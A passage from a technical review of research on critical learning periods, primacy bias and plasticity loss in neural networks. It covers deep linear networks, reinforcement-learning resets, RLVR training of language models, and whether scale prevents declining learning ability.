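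The same applied when the researchers kept the table and changed only the number of entries. Networks that trained for a long time on 1,000 entries and then received another 500 made worse predictions than networks that had all 1,500 from the start. A larger batch of new entries prevented this drop, which resembles the one Pawlak found in image classifiers that began with 2% of their pictures.

### Does depth make it worse?

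Kleinman and colleagues concluded that a bad first task harms deeper networks more. They divided each network's error by that of an equally deep network trained only on the final task. This measure favors shallow networks, because their error is high even without a first task. When the final table had rank 5, networks trained only on that table had errors of 0.795 with one layer, 0.053 with two and 0.0001 with three. A three-layer network whose error rose a hundredfold would therefore still predict better than a two-layer network that had no first task. The single-layer network appeared immune only because it never learned to predict. Each of its weights stands for one entry, so the weights for unknown entries never change.

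Shin and Yun (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, reached the opposite conclusion about depth. They trained networks on 2,000 entries of a rank-5 table and then 1,000 more, ending each stage when the loss fell below a threshold rather than after a fixed number of epochs. Starting with fewer entries clearly harmed two-layer networks but did little harm to deeper ones. In a network with three or more layers, the middle layers' weights contribute to every entry, so learning one entry affects all the others and pulls the whole table toward low rank. A two-layer network can learn entries in different rows and columns independently, and it picks up extra patterns when the data are sparse.

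The disagreement covers only part of what Kleinman and colleagues found. Shin and Yun's comparison concerns a first stage with too few entries from the right table. If the first table really has ten patterns, even a deep network must learn all ten. In the two-pathway network, it follows directly from the equations that the winner's advantage grows with depth.

Shin and Yun also proved why a two-layer network can fail to recover, using a two-by-two table. Suppose every entry of the true table is 1, which gives it rank 1. The network first trains on only the two diagonal entries. If its starting weights are small and do not mix the two, it learns each entry as a separate pattern and fills the remaining places with zeros, giving a table of rank 2. It then trains on the upper right entry as well. A network trained on all three entries from weights near zero would tend toward a table of rank 1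 and predict something close to 1 for the last entry. The pretrained network instead predicts a negative number. Only one error remains and its weights are already large, so it corrects the error quickly and leaves both patterns in place. Shin and Yun proved a similar result for larger tables, provided the pretrained network starts the second stage with a small enough error.

### Able to learn, but with a different result

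These findings seem to conflict with those of Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado (2024), who report in *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity. They trained networks on handwritten digits with random labels and replaced the labels every 100 epochs, so the networks had to memorize each new set. Linear networks with 1 to 16 layers memorized later sets no worse than earlier ones, and some of the deeper networks improved. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, did much better at first but eventually fell behind the linear networks at every depth.

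Lewandowski and colleagues also proved part of this. A single linear layer has one best solution for each task, and given enough steps, gradient descent gets close to it from any starting point. With several layers, a mode can get stuck at zero only if two of the weights along its path are zero at once. The researchers showed that modes don't get stuck in a simplified network that keeps them separate, as long as the weights start at different random values, because weights that start out different never become equal and so can't both be zero.

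Lewandowski and colleagues asked whether a network can still fit new training data, whereas Kleinman and colleagues asked which of several solutions it reaches. After an early block, the two-pathway network fits its data perfectly but relies almost entirely on one pathway. In Shin and Yun's small table, the pretrained network learns the new entry quickly but still gets the missing one wrong. They call this loss of plasticity, although the network can still learn. Training loss would not reveal the problem in either case, and in the two-pathway network neither would accuracy on new data. Lewandowski and colleagues make much the same distinction, attributing the critical periods to a deliberate defect in one half of the network, for which the other half compensates.

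Their reassuring result may not hold beyond linear networks. *Factor Imbalance and Plasticity Loss in Low-Rank Factorized Networks* studied nonlinear networks in which each layer is a product of two narrower matrices, so that each layer resembles a small linear network. These networks adapted to later tasks worse than networks with ordinary layers. Narrowness alone did not explain the difference, since holding one of the two matrices fixed changed the results considerably.

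### What the model leaves out

The equations for the two pathways assume extremely small steps. With larger steps, the winner may not keep its place, as Kim and Lee (2026) showed in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*. The reason lies in how sharply the loss curves around a solution. Gradient descent can settle at a solution only if this sharpness is less than 2 divided by the learning rate. Otherwise each step overshoots by more than the last. For a mode that two balanced pathways have fully learned, the sharpness is

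D (K_A^(2−2/D) + K_B^(2−2/D))

For a mode of strength 10 in a three-layer network, the sharpness is 64.6 if one pathway carries the whole mode and 51.3 if the two pathways share it equally. At a learning rate below about 0.031, the network can settle with a single winner. Between 0.031 and 0.039, it can settle only if the pathways share the mode to some extent. Training in this range still produces a winner at first, but the output then oscillates around its target, which gradually moves strength from the winner to the other pathway until the solution is stable. Kim and Lee observed the same shift in a small nonlinear network. In a two-layer network, the sharpness is twice the mode's strength however the pathways divide it, so a larger learning rate does not favor sharing.

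The theory of Kleinman and colleagues requires a small learning rate, which fits the fact that Pawlak repaired blur damage with a larger one. But Pawlak's networks had no separate pathways, and nobody has shown that the larger learning rate helped them through the same mechanism.

The model also contains no noise. In *A Minimal and Flexible Model for Investigating Critical Learning Periods*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) studied a nonlinear network that can still be solved mathematically. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" while holding some of the student's units frozen. If the freeze lasted too long, those units never became active afterwards, and the student used only the others. With enough noise added to the teacher's answers, the frozen units eventually became active. This would be expected if a lack of error had kept them idle, since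 random noise prevents the error from vanishing. In another test, a student trained for a million steps on a slightly altered teacher and then for four million on the true one. Its progress stalled earlier than that of a student trained only on the true teacher. Lee and colleagues call the results preliminary and describe the effect as slower learning, so more training might have closed the gap.

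Like the single-pathway growth law, the worked example assumes that the starting weights line up with the modes in the data. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* removes this assumption for two-layer networks and gives exact solutions for networks that have already learned something else. The largest simplification, though, is that the task never changes in the two-pathway experiments. The later data never contradict what the winning pathway has learned, so these experiments do not test how hard a learned mode is to remove.

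## The case that the harm can be undone: primacy bias in reinforcement learning

In the experiments with blurred pictures and blocked pathways, researchers chose what the network learned from and when. A reinforcement-learning agent gathers its own data by acting, so a bad start can also spoil the data it learns from later. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that such agents tend to learn too much from their first experiences and too little from later ones. They also found that resetting some or all of an agent's weights to random values, while keeping its record of past experience, lets it relearn quickly and often do better than before. This is the best evidence for the second position, that a bad start does harm but the right intervention can undo it.

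### How an agent reuses its experience

An agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, over and over. Many agents learn to estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward that will follow from it. Waiting to see that total would be slow, so the agent corrects each estimate with the help of the next one. Suppose action a in state s earned reward r and led to state s′, where the agent would choose action a′. The network then adjusts its estimate Q(s, a) toward the target

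r + γQ(s′, a′)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Because the target contains another of the network's own estimates, an error in one estimate can spread to others.

The agent keeps its experiences in a store called the replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. The replay ratio is the number of training updates per step in the environment. A high ratio lets the agent learn more from each experience, which helps when experience is hard to collect. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) notes that the best agents now commonly make four or more updates per step.

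Random sampling favors old experiences because they have been in the buffer longest. If the agent keeps every experience and samples evenly, after T steps the expected number of times it has trained on an experience from step t is proportional to ln(T/t). After a million steps, it has used an experience from step 1,000 about ten times as often as one from step 500,000.

### A failing agent with good data

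Nikishin and colleagues define the primacy bias as "a tendency to overfit initial experiences that damages the rest of the learning process". They tested an extreme case by training an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. The agent used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate their values. They let it collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on those alone and then trained it normally, with one update per step. After almost a million new steps, it still had not recovered. A penalty on large weights did not help at any of the eleven strengths they tried.

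No developer would train an agent that way, so a second experiment used a more realistic replay ratio of 9. The agent again did poorly. The researchers then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with the same design but random weights. The new agent learned quickly and came close to the best possible score.

The new agent started with the same experience on the same task, so the problem was in the failing agent's network, not its data. In a related test, resetting only the optimizer had almost no effect, which suggests that the problem was in the weights. The new agent later collected its own experience, so the experiment does not show that the old data alone would have been enough for it to succeed. The failing agent's weights may have been overfitted, but any other lasting fault in the network would have given the same result.

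### What resets achieve

If the problem is in the weights and the data are sound, the obvious remedy is to discard the weights. Nikishin and colleagues tested this with three algorithms, resetting some or all of the network at regular intervals. For SAC, they reset the entire network every 200,000 steps. For DrQ, which controls simulated robots from camera images, they reset the last three of seven layers. For SPR, which plays Atari games, they reset the last of five layers.

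All three improved on the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results so that a few extreme ones don't dominate. SPR rose from 0.380 to 0.478, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. On robot tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, SAC rose from 501 to 656 and DrQ from 569 to 762. With resets, SPR's average score went up in 18 of 26 games and down in the other eight, including Pong. Two standard protections against overfitting, dropout and a penalty on large weights, lowered the scores of both SAC and DrQ.

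The benefit depended heavily on the replay ratio, as SAC's interquartile means on ten robot tasks show:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, resets seem to have lowered performance, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. At many updates per step, the agent performed very poorly without resets. This fits the idea that agents overuse their early data, but more updates per step also means more training on later data, so the result does not show that the earliest experiences are the cause.

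After a reset, performance drops sharply, but on some tasks it returns to its earlier level within a few thousand steps. The agent can relearn this fast because the buffer still holds everything it has experienced. When the researchers also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch and did much worse. Returning the reset layers to their original random values worked as well as giving them new ones. The problem therefore came from what training did to the weights, not from their initial values.

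Even a brief drop in performance can matter if the agent is controlling something real. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) describes how to prevent the drop by using several agents instead of one.

### When a poor policy gathers poor data

A reinforcement learning agent's actions determine what data it collects, so an agent that has learned to act badly may never see what good behavior leads to. A classifier damaged by blur, by contrast, still receives the same sharp pictures as a healthy one. A robot that keeps falling over fills its buffer with falls, learns little about running and goes on falling. Nikishin and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle and argue that a reset can reverse it, since an agent that makes better use of its old data will act better and so collect better data.

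Their own experiments suggest that the circle was not the main problem in the cases they examined. The failing four-legged robot had gathered data good enough for a new agent to learn from. In another task, which gives a reward only for swinging a pole upright, an agent had succeeded in about 2% of its attempts, which gave it the experience it needed, but it made no progress.

Resets help less when the buffer contains nothing useful. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) tried SAC on a set of very hard tasks with a simulated dog. With resets alone, it did no better than an agent acting at random.

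### Overfitting or runaway estimates?

Hussing and colleagues also dispute that overfitting causes the problem. They repeated the priming experiment on a simpler task, with 1,000 data points and up to 100,000 updates. More updates delayed learning, but many agents eventually recovered without a reset, while others remained stuck. During priming, the agents' value estimates had grown far too large, even for actions already in the data. An overfitted network should be accurate on the data it has seen, so this was a different kind of failure.

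They think it begins when the network overestimates the value of an action the agent has never tried. That estimate enters the targets for other actions, and the optimizer's momentum, which carries each update partly in the direction of earlier ones, drives the values higher still. To stop this, they rescaled the input to the value network's last layer to always have length 1. Even after 100,000 priming updates, an agent with this change began learning immediately. On standard tasks, it did about as well with eight updates per step as an ordinary agent with resets did with 32. It also learned the dog tasks.

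Runaway estimates appeared at arbitrary points in normal training, not only at the start, so "primacy bias" may be a misleading name for part of the problem. But these estimates do not explain everything, because resets still improved the modified agent at 32 updates per step. *SimBa* (2024) similarly reports that another network design kept improving up to 16 updates per step without resets and improved more with them.

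Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to the sensors of three simulated robots. The ability to learn fell most sharply early in training, and the advantage of resets grew with the noise. In the worst failures, though, the main problem was again runaway value estimates. The evidence that the harm can be repaired is therefore stronger than the evidence that overfitting causes it. Resets and rescaling both help, and a reset works even if nobody knows whether the cause was overfitting, runaway estimates or units that had stopped responding.

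### Primacy bias in language models

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, to make language models better at mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The model learns from answers it has just produced, so there is no growing buffer in which old experiences get used more than new ones.

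*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the term differently. Here the early experience is pretraining, and the bias is the model's tendency to rely too much on representations it already has. Training then mostly improves performance on problems the model could already solve and does little for harder ones.

Their explanation is that RLVR operates in the "lazy" regime, in which the weights θ stay so close to their pretrained values θ₀ that the network's output is nearly a linear function of the change:

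f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f in this formula depends only on the pretrained network. Training can reweight the features from pretraining but can't build new ones, so it is slow where those features fit the problem badly.

They first tested the idea on handwritten digits, where they could control the early data. They pretrained a network on an uneven mix, in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest, and then trained it further by rewarding correct answers. The more uneven the early mix, the longer the network then took to learn the rare digits. This is entrenchment by the comparison set out earlier, but it is mild, because the network eventually classified its rare training examples perfectly.

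For language models, the researchers compared published models with their linear approximations, using a measure of disagreement that is zero when two sets of predictions match. The disagreement was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two fine-tuned on worked examples. This confirms that reinforcement learning changed the models little. It does not show that pretraining had made them rigid, since almost any network looks linear over a small enough change. One model from each group started from the same pretrained model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which evidently could still change a great deal when fine-tuned on worked examples.

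The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems sorted by difficulty. They measured Pass@128, the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts. A problem that the model solves only 1% of the time still scores 72%, so the measure reflects whether the model can solve a problem at all more than how reliably it does. The original model scored 68.8% on a set of olympiad problems. Training on all the problems lowered the score to 67.9%, and training on only the easy ones lowered it to 66.4%. Training on only the hard ones raised it to 69.9%, even though the model's success rate on those training problems barely changed.

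These results suggest training on hard problems alone as a remedy. But when the researchers extended this training from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model forgot easier problems and its overall Pass@128 fell, even as it solved more and more of the problems that the original model had failed to solve. With a second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on hard problems gave 57.8% on the olympiad set, which was better than the 50.4% from training on everything but below the original model's 61.0%. The gains on Qwen were about one percentage point or less, and each configuration had only one run, so the evidence that the remedy preserves old abilities is stronger than the evidence that it adds new ones.

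### How early success reinforces itself

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, explains that training favors the easy problems because a model can learn only from answers it happens to produce. If a problem has one correct answer, which the model gives with probability p, then in the simplest version of the learning rule the average push toward that answer is proportional to p(1 − p). An answer with a probability of 50% therefore gets about 25 times as strong a push as one with a probability of 1%. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem it solves 1% of the time, there is about an 85% chance that all 16 will be wrong, and under common training methods the model then learns nothing from the problem. A probability that starts near zero therefore hardly grows at first, like a singular mode of a linear network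 that starts near zero.

In the 2025 experiments, learning to solve some problems also made correct answers to others less likely, and this effect grew as training went on. A small mathematics model became more accurate on single attempts, but after about 300 steps its chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts had fallen below the original model's.

That model could reason either in ordinary language or by writing code. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems early on, so the model gradually stopped using code. This hurt its performance on Minerva, a test set where code had initially been more accurate.

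The researchers' remedy was to train only on problems where the model's most probable answer was wrong, and to penalize the model for drifting from the original model's answers. For a larger model, ordinary training raised single-attempt accuracy on Minerva problems from 11.6% to 29.4% but lowered the score for 256 attempts from 66.9% to 60.7%. With the remedy, the scores were 30.4% and 71.7%, so the model did not have to lose its rarer solutions. Two smaller models trained with the remedy still scored slightly below their originals on some tests when allowed many attempts.

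### What a reset would cost a language model

None of these remedies for RLVR is a reset. Resets work for game-playing and robot agents because much of what the agents have learned is also in the buffer. They may do harm when the buffer can't easily restore what they erase. Nikishin and colleagues found that resetting all five of SPR's layers clearly lowered its scores, and they suspect that the lower layers held representations that were hard to relearn. In a language model, nearly everything learned is in the weights. The closest thing to a buffer is the pretraining text, and relearning from it would mean repeating the longest stage of training. The model might also relearn the habit that the reset was meant to remove.

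Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tried a gentler method in *FIRE*. They replaced each weight matrix with the closest one whose singular values all equal 1, which preserves the patterns in the matrix but makes them equally strong. This worked better than ordinary resets when they continued training a small language model on new text. However, they kept the old text in the training data, so the model could relearn what it had lost.

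Another approach is to copy the behavior into a fresh network. Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn first from a fixed set of recorded data and then by acting. Training longer on the recordings hardly changed an agent's initial score but reduced how much it improved afterwards. Training a new network to imitate the old one's actions, and then having the new network learn by acting, restored much of the lost improvement. Because the method is designed to preserve behavior, it would also copy an unwanted habit unless developers found a way to leave it out.

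Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, found a similar problem in a language model with four billion weights. They fine-tuned it on worked mathematics solutions for either two or 32 passes through the data. The two versions then solved about equally many test problems on a single attempt, but the 32-pass version was far more certain of every word and gained much less from reinforcement learning. The researchers repaired it by moving all its weights partway back toward the pretrained model and resetting the units most responsible for its overconfidence to their pretrained values. This saved much of what fine-tuning had taught, because the pretrained model already knew a great deal. The repair could not remove a habit acquired in pretraining, because it relies on the pretrained weights.

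## What wears down the ability to learn, and whether scale prevents it

Resets help an agent even when nobody knows what was wrong with it. But to judge whether a repair would also make an early habit easier to change, researchers need to know whether early training reduced the network's general ability to learn (its plasticity) or made one particular thing it learned hard to change. Most of the research concerns loss of plasticity, and some of it follows networks through thousands of tasks.

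### Starting from half the data

The simplest case, which Pawlak also studied, is warm-starting, where the early data are merely incomplete. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an 18-layer network on a random half of their CIFAR-10 training pictures until it had learned them, then on all of them. They trained a second network on the full set from random weights. Both ended up fitting the training pictures, but with the Adam optimizer the warm-started network got 74.4% of new pictures right and the other got 78.0%. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%. Logistic regression, a single-layer model whose loss surface has no separate valleys, lost almost no accuracy from warm-starting. A few epochs on the half set were enough to lower the network's accuracy on new pictures. The learning rate was constant, so a falling rate was not the cause.

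Ash and Adams then tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate. Some warm-started networks matched those trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights also had little correlation with their starting weights, which suggests they had lost most of what they had learned in the first round. This supports the suspicion that Pawlak's learning-rate restart works more by erasing early training than by repairing it.

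A different remedy, called shrink and perturb, keeps more. Before the second round, it changes every weight θ to

λθ + p

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 and p is a little random noise. A warm-started network already fits the old pictures, so they produce small gradients and the new ones dominate the updates. Shrinking the weights evens this out. In a simple ReLU network with L layers, it multiplies the scores for all classes by λ^L, which leaves their order unchanged but makes the network less confident. With three layers and λ = 0.6, for example, a network that was 99% sure of one class over another becomes 73% sure. It gives the same answer as before, but the old pictures now produce sizable gradients again.

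Ash and Adams tested this by adding 1,000 pictures at a time. With λ = 0.6, the network was as accurate as one retrained from scratch after every addition, and it trained much faster. Early training had therefore left something useful in the weights, and the network could keep it without the usual loss of accuracy.

### Thousands of tasks

One switch from half the data to all of it is a poor test of whether a network can keep learning. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) used a much longer test built from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The network went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times, was tested on 200 new ones and then moved on to another pair of classes. The tasks did not get harder, so falling scores meant the network was getting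 worse at learning.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that scores fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear network achieves. Changing the step size affected when the decline began but did not prevent it.

In another test, the researchers trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, adding five classes at a time and continuing to train on the old ones. At first, the earlier training helped. After 40 classes, the network began to fall behind networks trained from scratch on the same classes, and by the time it had all 100, its accuracy was 5% lower. The researchers raised the learning rate back to 0.1 whenever they added classes. This is Pawlak's remedy, but it did not prevent the decline over 20 rounds of training.

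The worst failure occurred in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant got better at walking for about 3 million training steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt, even though neither the ant's body nor the floor had changed.

### Replacing the least useful units

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, is a reset on a very small scale. After every ordinary training update, the algorithm revises a usefulness score u for each unit:

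u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output, and the sum runs over the weights that carry this output to the next layer. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if the next layer hardly uses it. Every so often, the algorithm picks the lowest-scoring unit in each layer, skipping units it replaced recently. It resets the weights into that unit to new random values and sets the weights out of it to zero.

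Because of those zeros, the new unit does not affect the network's answers at first, but it also has a score of zero, so without a grace period the algorithm would immediately replace it again. In the CIFAR-100 test, the grace period was 1,000 updates, and the algorithm replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates. This rate was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. On the ImageNet tasks, shrink and perturb also preserved the ability to learn, as did L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights.

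### How learning could stall

Continual backpropagation works partly because it replaces dead units. A ReLU unit is dead if its input is negative for every example. It then always outputs zero and no gradient passes through it, so the weights leading into it stop changing. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a series of tasks that used handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a new way for each task. After 800 tasks, up to a quarter of the units were dead.

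Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, found that units tend to die just after a task changes. The network first has to become less confident in its old answers, which pushes a unit's input in large steps in the same direction for every example. A ReLU unit dies when its input is negative for every example, because it then outputs only zero and stops learning. Some units instead end up with only positive inputs, which they pass on unchanged, so they can still learn but act as linear units. A network with too many of these "zombie units" can represent only simpler functions.

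The optimizer can make the disruption worse. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by a running measure of their usual size, and by default it updates the average much faster than the measure of size. If a change of task makes steady gradients 100 times as large, Adam's steps are about 6.5 times their normal size ten updates later. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) showed that these oversized steps can make most of a small network's ReLU units output zero for every input, and that adjusting two of Adam's settings prevents this.

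Weights also tend to grow during long training. Adam's steps have a limited size, so large weights take longer to change. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) lists this among several possible explanations for why networks lose the ability to learn. At 0.001 per step, a weight of 0.1 can reach zero in 100 steps, but a weight of 10 needs 10,000. Large weights can also make the loss surface steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, which slows gradient descent.

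Another candidate is a fall in the effective rank of the representation, meaning roughly the number of independent dimensions it uses. Dohare and colleagues calculate it from the singular values of a layer's activity, scaled to add up to 1:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Four equal values give an effective rank of 4. If one value is 0.97 and the other three are 0.01 each, it is about 1.2. A few dimensions may be enough for the current task, but the next task may depend on differences between inputs that the layer no longer encodes. Since each task starts from the previous task's final weights, the loss of dimensions can accumulate.

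A loss surface that curves too sharply may make learning harder, because steps overshoot. In a 2023 experiment by Lyle and colleagues, one network followed gradient descent while another took random steps of the same size. The largest curvatures grew much faster under gradient descent, even when the researchers measured them on a task that neither network had trained on. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) instead attributes the decline in learning to a loss of curvature, which leaves the network with fewer directions in which to make progress.

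Large target values also wear down the ability to learn, and they may explain part of the primacy bias. In their 2024 paper, Lyle and colleagues trained networks to output random numbers with a large constant added. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later learned new targets, because representing it had swamped their other features. Reinforcement-learning agents face the same problem when they estimate long-run rewards. An agent that earns 1 point per step and discounts future rewards by 1% per step has to predict values near 100. The runaway estimates that Hussing and colleagues found could damage the network itself in the same way.

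### No single cause fits

To find out which of these changes cause the decline, Lyle and colleagues (2023) trained 128 agents on simple tasks and regularly tested how well each could learn random new targets. They measured the size of the weights, the rank of the weights, the rank of the features and the share of inactive units. Higher values of each measure went with better learning in one task and worse learning in another. Wider networks lost less plasticity, but even the widest that fit on one graphics processor lost some. The affected networks' loss kept falling, only more slowly, so they weren't stuck in bad solutions.

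Dohare and colleagues found a similarly puzzling result with dropout, which randomly silences units during training. Dropout made the loss of plasticity worse without any matching change in dead units, weight size or rank. In *AltNet*, Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026) still call the precise cause of plasticity loss unknown. Their remedy, a pair of networks that take turns acting and being reset, doesn't depend on knowing the cause.

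Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) proved in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that a high rank does not guarantee that a network can learn. In one of their examples, the representation of 100 inputs has an effective rank of 98, but the task depends entirely on a difference between two inputs that lies outside those 98 dimensions. The gradient is exactly zero and the network never improves, while a wide enough random network learns nearly the whole task in one step. The example is artificial, but it shows that whether a network can learn depends on the task. They therefore propose a measure that uses the new task's labels and multiplies the strength of the gradient by its consistency across examples. This measure was more reliable than the older ones at ranking networks by how well they would learn.

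If several causes operate independently, a remedy for one will leave the others in place. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues combined two remedies: layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard mean and spread and so protects the units, and weight decay, which limits the size of the weights. With both, networks generally improved over a sequence of 20 image tasks instead of declining. That sequence is short compared with those used by Dohare and colleagues, who found that a different kind of normalization helped at first but later did harm. Combining remedies does not always help. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that resets with layer normalization did worse than resets alone at every level of sensor noise they tried.

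The primacy bias may sometimes come from the training data rather than from damage to the network, because old experience outnumbers new. In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that when an agent's replay buffer holds k episodes, the newest makes up only 1/k of the data. If the agent has already fitted the older episodes, the gradient from new experience shrinks in the same proportion. Their theory also includes damage to the network, but their remedy is only to sample recent experiences more often, and it improved several kinds of agent.

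### Sudden and gradual change

Most of these tests switch tasks abruptly, which may exaggerate the problem. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) blended each task into the next, for example by mixing in a growing share of the new data. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn for much longer. Liu and Mou's explanation is that a small change in the task moves a minimum of the loss only slightly, so the weights can follow it, whereas a sudden change can leave them at a bad point on a new loss surface. Lyle and colleagues (2024) similarly found that replacing 1% of a network's random labels at a time did little harm, but replacing 10% at a time led to a rapid decline.

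However, a network can lose plasticity even when its inputs change slowly. Dohare and colleagues found this with all six types of unit they tried, although their network had only five hidden units.

### Language models of increasing size

Language models are far larger than the networks in most of these experiments, and they normally train on a mixture of text that changes little. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested whether they lose plasticity anyway. They trained eight models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the table that turns pieces of words into numbers. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. The cycle then started again with English, and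 the longest runs went through 48 cycles.

After every cycle, the researchers copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which is not closely related to any of the eight languages. They measured learning speed by the area under the copy's prediction-error curve, where a smaller area meant faster learning. They then discarded the copy, so the original never saw any Vietnamese. They restarted the optimizer for each language and kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so neither leftover optimizer state nor a falling learning rate could explain a decline.

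Training on other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Compared with its result after the first cycle, the 53-million-parameter model improved by 0.5% and the largest by more than 1.5%. But every model eventually got worse. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million parameters after the seventh. The researchers fitted a power law to the point at which the decline began:

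T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size lets it train on about 1.8 times as many tokens before the decline begins, which is slightly fewer tokens per parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, the law predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, close to where other researchers found that models of that size became harder to fine-tune. For seven billion parameters, it predicts a decline after about 9 trillion. But the fit is loose, and a seven-billion-parameter model is more than 20 times the size of the largest one in the study.

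The effects are also small, mostly changes of about a percent. The language a model had trained on last often affected its results more than the gradual decline did. Models learned Vietnamese better after English and worse after Japanese, so the trend was clear only when the researchers limited the comparison to tests that followed Chinese, German or Russian. Their baseline was the model after one full cycle, not a fresh network, so even a model that had declined may have learned Vietnamese faster than one starting from random weights.

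The decline also occurred without switching between languages. The three smallest models in this test, with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters, also eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when it trained on the languages in turn. Sudden changes therefore seem to speed up the decline.

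None of the internal changes usually blamed for a loss of learning ability matched the decline. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model declined more, even though its number of inactive units did not increase after the fifth cycle. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for a dozen cycles while learning got worse.

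Developers may be able to reduce the problem during pretraining. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, including one that taught them to avoid harmful answers. More weight decay than the usual 0.1 generally gave better results after fine-tuning. For a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining error, but 0.3 gave the best performance on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Choosing the model with the lowest pretraining error would therefore have led to worse reasoning performance after fine-tuning.

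### Slower at everything, or attached to one habit

Nearly all of these experiments measure how well a network learns something new, not whether it retains what it learned earlier. Lyle and colleagues used random targets so that no particular task would have an advantage, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues chose Vietnamese because it had little in common with the earlier languages. Ash and Adams drew both halves of their data from the same dataset, so the network had no distinctive habit to pick up from the first half.

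Dohare and colleagues checked whether the order of learning mattered in their CIFAR-100 test. The network became worse at learning overall, but its accuracy on a class had no correlation with when that class was introduced. Forgetting cannot have hidden an advantage for the first classes, because the network kept training on all the old classes.

Some older experiments gave a different result. In the early 2000s, psychologists trained small networks on one set of examples and later added more, as Dohare and colleagues recount in the earlier version of their paper. The networks made smaller errors on the original examples than on the added ones, even after the researchers accounted for how long each set had been in training. This advantage for early examples may not carry over to modern networks, because the networks in these experiments were shallow and used older training methods.

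The experiments on critical periods give the clearest examples of a specific learned feature lasting. The smooth filters that networks learned from blurred pictures persisted, and so did the winning pathway in a deep linear network, where there was no loss of plasticity.

The proposed causes also differ in whether they would preserve learned behavior. A dead unit no longer changes, but it outputs nothing, so it cannot preserve a behavior. Large weights could, because whatever they encode takes longer to change, but this would favor early learning only if it had led to larger weights.

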